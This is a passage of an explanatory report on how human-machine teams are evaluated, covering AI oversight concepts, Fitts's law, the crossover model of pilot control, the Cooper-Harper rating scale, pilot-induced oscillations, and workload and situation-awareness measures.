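# Judging Human-Machine Teams at the Interface: What Has Been Measured and What It Means for the Oversight of AI

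## What does it mean to judge a human-machine team at the interface?

A human-machine team is one or more people and one or more machines that work on a shared task and that evaluators judge as a unit. Examples are a pilot with an autopilot and a doctor with a program that reads scans. The man-machine interface (many engineers now say human-machine interface) is the set of displays, controls, messages and prompts through which the people and machines exchange information and commands. Much of the evidence about such teams comes from the interface, because an evaluator can observe what the machine displays and what the operator does far more easily than what the operator thinks or what happens inside the program. Evaluators depend on this evidence even more with AI systems, since often neither they nor the operator can work out from the machine's internals why it gave a particular answer.

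An AI tool in an emergency department might analyse a head scan, mark no suspect region, show a low probability of haemorrhage and draft a report. A radiologist might then look at the screen and press "approve". *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar case to work out what human oversight of AI involves.

An evaluator standing behind the radiologist could record the seconds between the result and the click, whether she opened the full series of images, whether she edited the draft, and how often she overrides the tool in a shift. A questionnaire afterwards could add her ratings of workload, awareness and trust. These are all interface-level measures, meaning that the evaluator takes them from what passes between person and machine, or from the person's behaviour and ratings, without looking inside the machine. The record would not include whether the patient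 was bleeding or what the radiologist would have concluded without the tool.

### The machine, the exchange and the outcome

Evaluators can work at three levels. They can test the machine alone by running it on scans with known diagnoses and counting its errors. They can study the exchange at the interface, as in the scene above. Or they can track the outcomes of the whole system in use, which here are missed bleeds, late diagnoses and needless treatment among real patients. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight at the level of outcomes, and count it as effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe.

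A good result at one level does not guarantee a good result at the next. Myke Cohen, a human-systems researcher, argues in Small Wars Journal's *Rethinking Artificial Intelligence at the Strategic Frontier* (2026) that developers evaluate AI mainly with benchmarks of the model, which rarely capture how the model's errors compound with human biases. He gives an example in which people respond differently to the same output, "90% confident". An airport security officer may find that too low to clear a bag and may search it by hand, while a clinician doing triage may find it implausibly high for a diagnosis.

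The main reason not to measure outcomes directly is that they are slow, costly or rare. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951), a report for the American Air Navigation Development Board, ten psychologists called safety and efficiency the "ultimate criteria" of air traffic control but conceded that researchers can seldom deal with them directly. Researchers instead use intermediate criteria, such as the speed and accuracy of particular decisions or the overload a process tolerates before it breaks down. The psychologists wrote that an intermediate criterion has to predict the ultimate one, and they acknowledged that the intermediate measures of safety were less well established than those of efficiency.

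### A measure that repeats and a measure that is right

That condition concerns validity, which is how well a measure captures or predicts what it is meant to. Reliability is how closely repeated measurements of the same thing agree. In ordinary speech "reliably judged" covers both, but a measure can be highly reliable and still have little validity.

Suppose a hospital runs 1,000 scans through the tool. Fifty patients have a bleed, and the tool misses 10 of them but makes no other mistakes. Radiologist A approves every result. Radiologist B reads the same scans, overrides the tool on 8 of the 10 misses and approves the rest. The hospital scores them on agreement with the tool, assuming that agreement shows a team is working smoothly. A scores 100 per cent but leaves 10 bleeds undetected, while B scores 99.2 per cent and leaves 2. If the hospital repeated the exercise with similar scans and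 the same radiologists, it would get nearly the same scores. The measure is therefore reliable, but it ranks the radiologist who leaves more bleeds undetected higher.

Rewarding disagreement instead of agreement would not fix the score either. Radiologist C, who overrides 8 correct results and none of the wrong ones, also scores 99.2 per cent. C misses all 10 bleeds and adds 8 false alarms. To tell B from C, the hospital needs to know which scans showed a bleed, and it has to get that information from outside the interface.

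Reliability still matters, because a measure that varies randomly from day to day cannot predict much. In classical test theory, the standard mathematics of psychological measurement, a measure's correlation with any outcome cannot exceed the square root of the measure's reliability. If two rounds of measurement correlate at only 0.49, the measure can correlate with the outcome at 0.7 at most. Higher reliability raises this limit, but a highly reliable measure can still predict the outcome poorly.

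Validity also depends on the test conditions. Fitts and his co-authors imagined two traffic-control systems. One performs slightly better under a light load but collapses under a heavy one, while the other still handles some of the traffic. An evaluator who tested only under light loads would choose the wrong system, and more tests of the same kind would support that choice. Fitts and his co-authors therefore wanted evaluators to increase the load until the systems broke down.

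### In the loop, on the loop

The value of clicking "approve" also depends on what would have happened without the click. Baum and Laux (2026) base their account of human involvement on this in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. The process cannot produce a decision without the contribution of a human in the loop, whom they compare to a gate. A human on the loop, whom they compare to a switch, stands outside a process that reaches decisions by default and can prevent, change or override them. If the hospital's software holds each report until the radiologist signs it, she is in the loop, even if signing is routine. If the software releases the report after ten minutes unless she objects, she is on the loop. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) put these two arrangements at adjacent levels, 5 and 6, on their scale of automation, but Baum and Laux hold that the person's role differs in kind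 between them.

Human oversight is hard to evaluate when the person doesn't intervene. If a radiologist in the loop leaves the room, the work stops and everybody notices. With a radiologist on the loop, the released reports are the same whether or not the radiologist is watching, as long as the tool makes no mistake. Baum and Laux accept that watching without intervening doesn't change the individual output. Its value lies in what the person would have done about a bad output, so an evaluator who has seen only good outputs has not yet observed that value.

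Supervisory control is an older term that covers both sides of this distinction. It means setting goals for an automated system, monitoring it and intervening, instead of steering it continuously. The person is in the loop if the machine carries out an instruction, reports back and waits for the next command, and on the loop if it keeps running while the person checks it from time to time. One person can hold several roles at once. In an example from Baum and Laux, a driver must confirm each lane change, may override the car's choice of route, and has no time to intervene in emergency braking, although she may have been able to set its sensitivity beforehand.

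Correction can also come after the AI has responded. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed the chat logs of an AI learning assistant that served 159 students. The tutors had to give feedback on at least five conversations a week. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of this feedback before using it, and the team updated the assistant with it only once. The tutors remained unsure whether their interventions mattered. In such a setting, a weekly count of feedback entries could have suggested steady oversight even though very little of the feedback reached the students.

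A person's presence in the decision chain is therefore weak evidence of oversight. Baum and Laux reserve the word "overseer" for someone whom an organisation has systematically prepared to monitor the system and who can intervene to reduce its risks substantially. Someone who has to approve every decision but does so without judging it is in the loop but is not an overseer. They find the same contrast in European law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation concerns decisions "based solely on automated processing", wording that a perfunctory human step can satisfy, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective oversight of high-risk systems. The radiologist may be both gate and overseer, but then she has to run a process while keeping a critical distance from it.

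In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue for dropping the phrase "human in the loop". Remote-controlled robots have a real loop, they point out, because information flows from sensors to a controller and commands flow back to the motors, but a diagnosis or a hiring decision has no such return path. The phrase can also mean either being kept informed or being in control, so a vendor can use it without disclosing what the human can see or stop. The complaint about vagueness is fair, and any evaluator who meets the phrase should ask for those details. It weakens Baum and Laux's definitions less, because they don't depend on a loop, only on what the process does when the person does nothing.

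### From steering to approving

In Fitts's day the pilot was often part of the control mechanism, correcting the aircraft's errors moment by moment. Fitts and his co-authors asked which functions should stay with people, and their answer became known as Fitts's list. They concluded that people surpassed the machines of 1951 at detecting faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising, drawing on long-term memory and reasoning from particular cases to general principles. Machines surpassed people in speed, power, routine work, short-term storage, computation and doing many things at once. They qualified the list because nobody could foresee what machines engineers would build. They also urged great caution about assuming that people could monitor complex automatic machines and take over when these failed, a worry that Lisanne Bainbridge later developed as the "ironies of automation". They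 preferred to have machines monitor people. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee behind the report, expected disagreement on this and wanted experiments to settle it.

Nine years later, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed a closer union of people and computers in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). He had kept a record of his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by searching, calculating and plotting. He admitted that this was a sample of one. He wanted computers to take over such work while people set the goals, judged the results and dealt with very improbable situations. He contrasted this with the semi-automatic systems of his time, in which operators mainly did whatever designers had failed to automate. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser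 or a command line. The person who approves its actions today may be judging its contributions, as Licklider hoped, or filling a gap in the automation.

Licklider also foresaw that analysts would struggle to separate the computer's contribution from the operator's when the computer suggested a course of action that agreed with the operator's own intuition. The click approving the scan, for example, records that the radiologist and the tool agreed, but not whether she examined the image or just accepted the tool's answer.

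### What the team has to achieve

How much this matters depends on what the hospital wants from the radiologist. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three aims of oversight, in increasing order of difficulty. The first is handover, where the person takes over when the machine fails or reaches the limit of its competence. She needs enough awareness of the situation to do so safely, and an evaluator can test this by staging a failure. The second is error detection, which is harder because the machine keeps producing answers and there may be no sign that one is wrong. The third is synergy, where the team does better than either the person or the machine alone. This requires appropriate reliance, which means following the machine when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

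A team can succeed at error detection and still fail at synergy. If radiologist B had overridden 30 of the tool's correct results besides catching 8 of its 10 misses, she would still have detected 80 per cent of its errors, but the team would have made 32 errors to the tool's 10. A hospital would not weigh a missed bleed and a false alarm equally, so the verdict also depends on how much harm each does. To establish synergy, an evaluator needs results on comparable cases for the tool alone, the radiologist alone and the pair, and a log of the pair at work contains at most one of the three.

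Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a problem of signal detection, in which the overseer gathers cues until they warrant action. The cues must be available, and she must notice them and interpret them correctly. She then needs the authority and skill to intervene, and an intervention that is feasible in the time left. An interface test can probe much of this for a single case. Other faults, such as a slow decline in the tool's accuracy as the patient population changes, only become visible across many cases. The framework adds a layer of oversight for these faults, in which developers or safety officers review many cases together, and a radiologist's test results at her own screen would not show whether that layer works.

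Judging evidence about a human-machine team therefore requires knowing what the evaluators measured, what that measure predicted about the system in use, and what it missed. For example, Cohen reports in Small Wars Journal substantial evidence that making an AI system more transparent can raise users' trust without improving their decisions. In such cases, evaluators who relied on trust ratings measured an attitude that failed to predict the quality of users' decisions, and the ratings did not show whether the trust was warranted.

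## How was control measured when a person steered the machine directly?

Interface measures have the best track record in manual control, where a person steers the machine continuously instead of approving what it does. When a pilot holds a heading, an instrument shows how far the aircraft has drifted, and an evaluator can record that error and every movement of the stick. Unlike the hospital scoring its radiologists, this evaluator needs no outside source for the right answer, because the instruments already show it.

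### Aiming at a target

The simplest case is a hand moving to a target. In *The Information Capacity of the Human Motor System*, Fitts (1954) had sixteen male students tap two metal plates in turn with a stylus. He told them to score as many hits as they could but to put accuracy before speed. The plates were 0.25 to 2 inches wide, and their centres were 2 to 16 inches apart. Counters wired to the plates recorded the hits and misses.

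The students took longer when the plates were narrower or further apart, and what mattered was mostly the ratio of distance to width. A 16-inch movement to a 2-inch plate took 0.39 seconds, and so did a 2-inch movement to a quarter-inch plate. Researchers now write Fitts's law as:

movement time = a + b log₂(2D/W)

D is the distance to the centre of the target and W is the target's width. The logarithm is the index of difficulty, in bits. Doubling the distance adds one bit, and so does halving the width. The constants a (a fixed time) and b (the extra time per bit) come from fitting a straight line to the data. Fitts did not include a in 1954 because he expected the time to be directly proportional to the index. A line fitted to his sixteen averages for a light stylus gives a = 0.013 seconds and b = 0.095 seconds per bit, so the time was nearly proportional to the index.

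Fitts proposed that the nervous system can handle only so much information per second while it controls a movement. He ran two further experiments, in which other students moved washers from pin to pin or pins from hole to hole. The best rates in all three tasks were around 10 to 12 bits per second, which supported his explanation. Muscle power mattered much less. When Fitts replaced the one-ounce stylus with a one-pound stylus, the students slowed only slightly in most conditions, and their rates with the two styluses correlated at 0.97 across the sixteen conditions. The law fits worst for very easy movements. For 2-inch plates 2 inches apart, the fitted line predicts 0.11 seconds, but the students took 0.18 seconds.

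Fitts had between 613 and 2,669 taps for each condition, and success was judged by which plate the stylus touched. Few studies of human-machine teams have such plentiful and unambiguous data. But Fitts's law predicts only how quickly a person can make an aimed movement, such as the radiologist reaching for the "approve" button. An evaluator couldn't use it to judge whether she should press the button.

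### Pilot and aircraft as one loop

A pilot makes continuous corrections, and each movement of the stick changes the error the pilot sees next. *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior* (McRuer and Krendel, 1974) describes tests in which a professional instructor pilot watched an error on a screen and pressed a stiff stick to keep that error near zero while the target moved in a random-looking way. The experimenters changed how the stick affected the error from one test to the next.

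When the stick set the speed at which the controlled object moved, the trace of the pilot's output looked like a copy of the error, scaled and 0.14 seconds late. When the stick set the acceleration, the pilot responded to how fast the error was changing, and the delay grew to 0.43 seconds. A second, less trained operator had a stick that set the position directly. That operator let the error accumulate over time and responded to the total, with a delay of 0.18 seconds. In each case the person supplied whatever the machine lacked, so that person and machine together behaved in much the same way. McRuer and Krendel called this the crossover model:

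Y_p Y_c = ω_c e^(−τs) / s

Y_p describes how the pilot turns an error into a stick movement, and Y_c describes how the aircraft turns a stick movement into motion. The 1/s stands for integration (adding up over time), τ is the total delay and ω_c is the crossover frequency. Together, the pilot and aircraft correct an error at a speed proportional to what the error was τ seconds ago. If the crossover frequency is 3 radians per second, a 1-degree error makes the aircraft move at 3 degrees per second to correct it. The pilot and aircraft closely follow target movements at frequencies well below the crossover frequency and hardly follow those well above it.

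The model is an approximation. In the tests, it held for four of the six kinds of machine, and for the two unstable ones only at higher frequencies. McRuer and Krendel treated the random part of the pilot's output as noise. MathWorks, whose simulation software includes the model, warns that it is valid only around the crossover frequency and not for sudden steps in the input.

Within those limits, the model predicts when the loop will become unstable. Feedback fails when corrections arrive so late that they add to the error instead of reducing it, which happens at a lag of 180 degrees, or half a cycle. Integration alone causes 90 degrees of lag, and the delay adds more. The phase margin is what remains at the crossover frequency:

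phase margin = 90° − (ω_c × τ × 180°/π)

At a crossover of 3 radians per second, a total delay of 0.3 seconds adds 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 radians of phase lag, or about 52 degrees, which leaves a margin of about 38 degrees. If a gust upsets this aircraft, it overshoots and swings back, but after one cycle of about 1.5 seconds the swing has shrunk to about 15 per cent of its former size. With a delay of 0.5 seconds, the margin falls to about 4 degrees, each swing is nearly 90 per cent as large as the one before, and the motion takes about ten seconds to halve. With a delay slightly above 0.52 seconds, there is no margin left and the swings grow. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the human part of the delay is typically 0.1 to 0.25 seconds, so the machine would usually account for at least half of a total delay of 0.5 seconds.

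The pilot can restore the margin by correcting more gently. At a crossover frequency of 2 radians per second, the same half-second delay leaves about 33 degrees. However, the pilot then follows the target less precisely. McRuer and Krendel derived a rule of thumb that the typical error for a slowly moving target is inversely proportional to the crossover frequency. If the target's movements contain frequencies up to 1 radian per second, lowering the crossover frequency from 3 to 2 radians per second raises the error from roughly a fifth of the target's own movement to roughly three tenths.

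An evaluator can estimate the crossover frequency and the delay from the recorded error and stick movements, then calculate how close the pair is to losing control. Here, a measure taken at the interface has a known mathematical relation to an outcome that matters. *Development and Application of a Hybrid Control Theory Model* extends this with a system based on McRuer's model that continuously tracks the pilot's gain (the strength of the corrections) and delay to detect trouble on the flight deck.

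### The Cooper-Harper scale

Because pilots adapt, two aircraft can produce the same tracking error even when one is far harder to fly. In the NASA technical note *The Use of Pilot Rating in the Evaluation of Aircraft Handling Qualities*, Cooper and Harper (1969) gave this as a main reason for not relying on measured performance. A pilot can keep performance steady across a wide range of aircraft, but this leaves less capacity for other duties and planning ahead. They concluded that only the pilot could weigh the result against the effort it took.

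On their scale, the pilot grades the aircraft for a particular task by answering up to three questions. The first is whether the aircraft is controllable. If not, it gets a 10. The second is whether the pilot can achieve adequate performance with a tolerable workload. If not, the grade is 7, 8 or 9. The third is whether the aircraft is satisfactory without improvement. If not, the grade is 4, 5 or 6; if so, it is 1, 2 or 3. The pilot then uses the descriptions of the individual grades to choose within the range. In these descriptions, "compensation" means extra effort to make up for the aircraft's faults.

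| Grade | Aircraft | What the pilot achieves, and with how much compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Excellent | Desired performance, none needed |
| 2 | Good, negligible faults | Desired performance, none needed |
| 3 | Fair, mildly unpleasant | Desired performance, minimal |
| 4 | Minor but annoying faults | Desired performance, moderate |
| 5 | Moderately objectionable faults | Adequate performance, considerable |
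| 6 | Very objectionable but tolerable faults | Adequate performance, extensive |
| 7 | Major faults | Less than adequate performance at the tolerable limit, though control is not in doubt |
| 8 | Major faults | Control, considerable |
| 9 | Major faults | Control, intense |
| 10 | Major faults | Loss of control during part of the task |

A grade means little until the test team has defined the task and the standard. For a landing, Cooper and Harper suggested measuring the vertical speed at touchdown and the scatter around the intended touchdown point. Suppose a team defines desired performance as touching down within 50 metres of a mark, and adequate performance as within 150 metres. A pilot who keeps within 50 metres with moderate compensation gives a 4, while one who works considerably harder and can only keep within 150 metres gives a 5. The team must also specify the weather, the instruments,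 any failures and the pilot's other duties, since a rating from calm daylight may not apply at night in turbulence.

Cooper and Harper relied on trained evaluation pilots, who usually judged the aircraft by their own skill rather than guessing at someone else's. To learn how skill affected the result, the team was supposed to use pilots with different levels of experience. The pilots also had to explain their ratings during the flight or immediately afterwards. Without those comments, an engineer could not tell whether a rating of 6 reflected the aircraft, a flaw in the experiment or a pilot's misunderstanding of the task.

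Cooper and Harper discussed how well raters agree but gave no coefficient of agreement. They wrote that large disagreements usually came from incomplete planning of the test, and that comparable ratings required a common basis. Their account shows that raters could easily lack one. Some words in an earlier version of the scale had different connotations in the United States, England and France. Some pilots worked through the decisions in order, while others looked for the description that fitted best. In one programme, an airline pilot rated some landing characteristics at 5 and 6, which counts as tolerable, but later remarked, judging as a buyer rather than as a pilot, that his airline would accept nothing worse than 4½. Rotor & Wing's *Flight-Test Icon Takes Last Flight* adds that pilots unconsciously compare an aircraft with others they have flown, and describes the scale as the industry's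 standard metric.

The scale therefore has a good procedure for reducing disagreement, but its wide use does not show how much disagreement remains. Averaging the ratings can also hide disagreement. Cooper and Harper accepted that the grades are ordered but not equally spaced, and they warned engineers about arithmetic that assumes equal spacing. If one pilot gives a 3 and another a 7, the average of 5 suggests a tolerable aircraft, although the second pilot could not achieve adequate performance in it.

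### Oscillations that the evaluation missed

A pilot-induced oscillation is an unstable swing that the pilot's own corrections sustain. Cooper and Harper included a separate six-point classification for it. The scale runs from no tendency for the pilot to cause unwanted motion to cases where even normal control can start a growing oscillation, and the pilot has to stop it by releasing the stick or holding it still. This is difficult close to the ground, where the instinct is to correct harder.

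On 25 April 1992, a YF-22, the prototype of the F-22 fighter, crashed at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The test pilot, Tom Morgenfeld, was making a low pass over the runway and had raised the landing gear when the nose began to pitch up and down, about 40 feet above the ground. His corrections failed to damp the motion, and the tail surfaces reached the maximum speed at which they could move. The aircraft struck the runway and burned, but Morgenfeld survived. A similar oscillation had caused Sweden's JAS 39 Gripen to crash on landing in 1989. Engineers revised its control software, but another Gripen crashed in a similar way during a display over Stockholm in 1993.

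An aircraft can pass its tests and then behave like this partly because its control surfaces can only move so fast. Suppose a tail surface can move at 40 degrees per second at most, and the pilot makes corrections at 3 radians per second. A command that swings 10 degrees each way requires a peak of 30 degrees per second, so the surface keeps up, and a gentle test would show no sign of the problem. A command that swings 30 degrees each way requires 90 degrees per second, and the surface falls behind by about 46 degrees of phase, which is more than the whole 38-degree margin in the earlier example. The surface also moves less far than the pilot commands, which by itself would make the loop more stable, but a pilot who pulls harder to get the expected response cancels that benefit.

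After several accidents and incidents, NASA commissioned *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997) from an independent committee of the National Research Council. Most of the severe oscillations for which the committee had flight recordings involved control surfaces moving at their maximum speed. In most cases the pilots described the onset as sudden and unexpected, and the committee called such events "cliff-like" because the aircraft may fly superbly until they begin. It attributed most severe events to the design of the aircraft, especially its flight control system, rather than to pilot error. Analysts can often find a sequence of actions in hindsight that would have saved the aircraft, but a pilot usually can't work it out in time.

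Many of the new designs were fly-by-wire, meaning that electrical signals carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces. Almost all new fly-by-wire aircraft had experienced some unwanted coupling between pilot and aircraft during development. The committee did not consider the technology inherently more or less prone to severe events, but noted that the stick may not indicate when a surface has reached its limit, so the pilot can unknowingly keep commanding a movement that the aircraft cannot deliver.

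The committee also found weaknesses in the evaluations. Existing design criteria were generally useful for oscillations in which the aircraft's response stays proportional to the command, but not for the cliff-like kind. Simulators had reproduced oscillations that had already happened in flight but had not reliably predicted new ones, partly because it is hard to make a pilot in a simulator feel urgency. Hess's *Unified Theory for Aircraft Handling Qualities and Adverse Aircraft-Pilot Coupling* offered a mathematical method for predicting both handling grades and oscillation ratings, but it covered only motion about a single axis and used linear models of the aircraft, which leave out limits on how fast the control surfaces can move.

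Test pilots' ratings could miss faults in a new aircraft, because test pilots adapt so quickly that they may compensate for a fault without noticing it. The National Research Council considered two or three test pilots too few when an aircraft's characteristics were only marginally acceptable, and wanted operational pilots to take part as well. Adding pilots would not have helped much if they all flew the same undemanding task, since they might all have given the aircraft a good rating. The council therefore also called for periods of free flying in which pilots looked for conditions where the aircraft's handling suddenly deteriorated.

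The committee also could not rely on service records to find what the tests had missed. It saw a "curious disconnect" between development, where events were frequent, and service, where almost none were reported. Manufacturers may have fixed the faults before delivery. But events in service may also have gone unrecorded or unreported, because operators routinely remove the elaborate test recorders when an aircraft enters service, and airline pilots who lack training in these oscillations often blame their own flying. The committee could not determine how far the lack of reports meant that events in service were rare.

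### What made judgement possible

Manual control was unusually easy to study because feedback was fast. At a crossover frequency of 3 radians per second, an oscillation near the limit of stability takes about two seconds per cycle, so in a few minutes of hard flying the evaluator can see dozens of times whether errors shrink or grow. The pilot also sees each error at once, so the evaluator can learn from a failure to correct it without first working out whether the pilot could have known about it, as would be necessary if the error appeared only weeks later.

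The engineers also had equations for how the aircraft responded to the stick, and they could change one characteristic, repeat the task and compare the ratings. Cliff-like oscillations occurred where their knowledge of the aircraft was incomplete. An advanced fly-by-wire system has many modes, and the committee judged that even its designers, let alone its pilots, would have difficulty anticipating every interaction between system and pilot. When the control system changed its behaviour, the pilot was in effect flying a different aircraft from the one rated in ordinary flying.

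Finally, the test tasks had to resemble the worst conditions the machine would meet in use. The Society of Flight Test Engineers' *Handling Qualities* recommends repeatable tasks that require control rapid enough to stress the system and last long enough to distinguish a brief disturbance from lasting behaviour. Aerial refuelling and precise landings fit that description better than level cruising. Surprise is harder to include. Cooper and Harper had pilots imitate it by deliberately delaying their reactions, and regulators who certify aircraft still have to assume how quickly a pilot will respond to a failure. Even a well-chosen task helps only if someone acts on the result. The National Research Council found that engineers had sometimes detected a susceptibility to oscillation early in development, in analysis or simulation, but managers or designers dismissed it because the tasks seemed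 unlike real flying.

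## How well do measures of workload, awareness and trust work?

A person who supervises an automated system may not touch the controls for hours, so engineers have no corrections to analyse as they do in manual control. De Winter, Eisma and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness based on eye movements in relation to the task environment*, quote the psychologist Christopher Wickens as saying that operators act less but still have to understand the system in case it goes wrong. Evaluators therefore tried to measure how hard the operator is working, what she knows about the situation and how much she trusts the machine, all of which they have to infer.

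### Rating workload

Workload is how much of a person's limited mental capacity a task takes up. Operators can rate it with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire they fill in during a task or just after it. *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* (Hart and Staveland, 1988) drew on ratings of ten possible factors from 16 experiments, which ranged from simple mental tasks to supervisory control and simulated flight. The final index has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and the person's own performance. The performance scale runs from good to bad, so a higher score on any of the six means more load.

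In the original version each participant also weights the scales. She goes through all 15 possible pairs and picks the member of each pair that matters more to her idea of workload. A scale's weight is the number of times she picks it, from 0 to 5. Suppose a radiologist gives these ratings out of 100:

| Scale | Rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 |
| Time pressure | 70 | 4 |
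| Effort | 60 | 3 |
| Frustration | 40 | 2 |
| Own performance | 30 | 1 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 |

Multiplying each rating by its weight, adding the products and dividing by 15 gives a workload score of about 65. The plain average of the six ratings, known as the raw TLX, is 48. A colleague who gave the same ratings but ranked the scales in the opposite order would have a weighted score of 32.

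Many researchers skip the weights. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) gives the usual reasons: weighting takes time, and some studies found weighted and raw scores to be highly correlated. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, surveyed 550 studies that used or reviewed the index. Of the 29 that compared the two versions, some found the raw score more sensitive, some less and some the same, "so it seems you can take your pick". That is fair advice for comparing two displays, because highly correlated scores put them in much the same order, but not for checking a score against a fixed limit, since in the example the weights alone move the result from 32 to 65.

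Hart's survey gives good evidence that the index responds when experimenters make a task harder. There is less evidence that its ratings are repeatable. *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), an entry in the HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of scales for research on human-robot interaction, reports that the original paper tested validity but did not measure reliability. Hart also admitted that her tally of successes and failures was simplistic. When ratings stay the same after a change to the task, it is almost impossible to tell whether the index missed a change in workload or workload stayed the same.

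Hart saw the separate scales as one of the workload index's lasting strengths because they help designers locate a problem. If a new display raises time pressure but not mental demand, the designer knows where to start. But users kept finding that the scales correlate with each other, which Hart explained by saying that they all measure aspects of the same underlying thing. This supports adding the scales together but weakens the case for reading them separately, since a gap between two closely related scales may be mostly noise. Hendy and colleagues, cited in *Investigating the Task Load*, went further and suggested that a single rating would be enough.

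### When workload and performance part company

High workload often doesn't mean poor performance, and Yeh and Wickens (1988) explained why in *Dissociation of Performance and Subjective Measures of Workload*. People who try harder at a difficult task tend to perform better and also report more workload. When two tasks compete for the same eyes or hands, performance can suffer badly while workload ratings change much less, because the ratings mostly follow total effort. Hart adds that watching for rare events looks undemanding, but the boredom can make the workload extremely high.

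Cooper and Harper had asked pilots about effort for the same reason. When someone is supervising a machine, though, a drop in rated workload can be misleading. If a radiologist's workload falls after the hospital installs an AI tool, the tool may have spared her tedious searching, or she may have stopped checking its results. Either would lower her score, and the hospital would want to know which had happened before calling the change an improvement.

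### Freezing the simulation

Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The best-known test of it is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which the engineer Mica Endsley introduced in 1988. The evaluator stops a simulation at moments the operator can't predict, blanks the screens and asks the operator about all three. A pilot might have to give the current altitude, say whether the fuel is sufficient and predict which aircraft will come into conflict. Experts with full knowledge of the situation supply the correct answers.

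*The effect of working memory training on situation awareness* describes one such test in a flight simulator. The researchers froze the flight six times, for up to five minutes each, and asked 38 questions in all. Participants turned away from the instruments to write their answers, and their score was the number of correct answers. *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a review of 14 earlier reviews covering at least 477 studies, reports that combining all the questions into one score or using only one or two freezes can make SAGAT less sensitive.

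Sensitivity here means the share of studies in which SAGAT detected a difference in awareness that the researchers had expected, for example between two displays or between novices and experts. *Measuring Situation Awareness* reports a sensitivity of 85.5 per cent across 152 studies, and 94 per cent in the 64 that used the method as intended. Both figures come from Endsley's (2021) *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, which covered 243 studies. In a rival method, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the screens stay on and participants answer one question at a time while they work. Its sensitivity was only 64 per cent.

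These are good results for a psychological measure, but the calculation treats the researchers' expectation as the truth. If a new display made no difference to awareness, a test that found no difference would be right but would still count as a failure. Journals are also more likely to publish studies that find the expected difference, which would push the percentage up.

Asking operators to rate their own awareness is much easier than using SAGAT or SPAM, but the ratings mostly don't agree with the results of those measures. *Measuring Situation Awareness* reports Endsley's explanation that self-ratings reflect confidence and workload more than awareness. Self-ratings also depend on the outcome, so a person who has just done well may rate her awareness highly even if she missed much of what was happening.

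### Awareness or memory?

The screens go blank during a freeze probe, so the operator has to answer from memory. *Measuring Driver Perception* objects that freeze probes measure recollection instead of awareness. De Winter and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers forgot information during the 14 seconds it took them to report it. They also point out that skilled people act on much that they can't put into words, as experienced drivers do when they change gear.

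Endsley replies that SAGAT does not depend too heavily on memory. Her review found no support for a link between SAGAT scores and working memory, and she had argued earlier that multiple-choice questions help people retrieve what they took in automatically. None of the 11 studies in her review that tested whether the freezes harm performance found that they did. Her evidence on forgetting and interruption is better than the critics' general worries, though an individual study has found that freezes harmed performance.

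The critics' stronger point is that operators don't try to remember information they can look at again on the display. De Winter and colleagues describe a planning task in which teams communicated by voice alone, by video or over a data link. SAGAT scores fell as the medium became richer, apparently because the equipment now held information people had previously had to remember. An evaluator who relied on the scores would have chosen voice alone. SAGAT therefore works better for comparing two displays that hold much the same information than for comparing one that holds a lot with one that holds little. SPAM avoids this problem by leaving the display on, but operators may postpone a question until they are less busy, and scores correlate with workload.

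Both methods require someone to determine the correct answers, which is harder with AI. In a flight simulator, experts can look up the altitude and calculate where the aircraft will be in a minute. But there may be no expert with the full knowledge needed to say what an AI system will do next, or why it flagged one scan and passed another. The evaluator can run the system to see what it does, but this gives answers only for the cases she runs.

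### How well does awareness predict performance?

Endsley's review also reported that awareness scores predict performance well, with average correlations of 0.46 for SAGAT and 0.41 for SPAM. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, objected that these averages included only correlations that were statistically significant or nearly so. Endsley had left out the rest because, she argued, not every kind of awareness is relevant to every kind of performance. She had also given a paper the top score for predictiveness if it contained at least one significant result, however many other results it reported.

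Such a filter can inflate results. The typical study had 24 participants, so a correlation had to reach about 0.34 to be significant on a one-tailed test. An average of significant results therefore can't fall below 0.34, even if the true correlation is much smaller. Bakdash and colleagues calculated that a study of this size would have a 41 per cent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.29. The typical paper reported three correlations. If these are independent, the chance that at least one is significant is 1 − 0.59³, or about 79 per cent, and the paper would then get full marks.

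A reanalysis of 38 of the papers included all 241 reported correlations, and the average fell from 0.46 to 0.29. Even 0.29 may be too high, because some papers mention a non-significant result without giving the number, so it could not be included. A larger meta-analysis (Bakdash, 2021) covered 678 correlations from 77 papers, using ten measures of awareness. The average was 0.26, with a plausible range for individual correlations from −0.15 to 0.60. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) pooled 87 studies and again found a moderate positive association.

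A correlation of 0.26 means that awareness scores account for about 7 per cent of the variation in performance. The range of correlations is more troubling for an evaluator than the average, because she can't tell in advance whether better scores with a new system will go with clearly better performance or no improvement.

Endsley's filter was meant to remove irrelevant pairs of questions and performance measures, which dilute the average. For example, a controller's knowledge of one aircraft's altitude should not predict how quickly she accepts another aircraft into her sector. But Endsley used the results to decide which pairs were relevant. Researchers could instead state beforehand which question should predict which aspect of performance, and then report every pair they named. Until they do, the average over all reported results is the safer guide.

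### What unreliable measures do to a correlation

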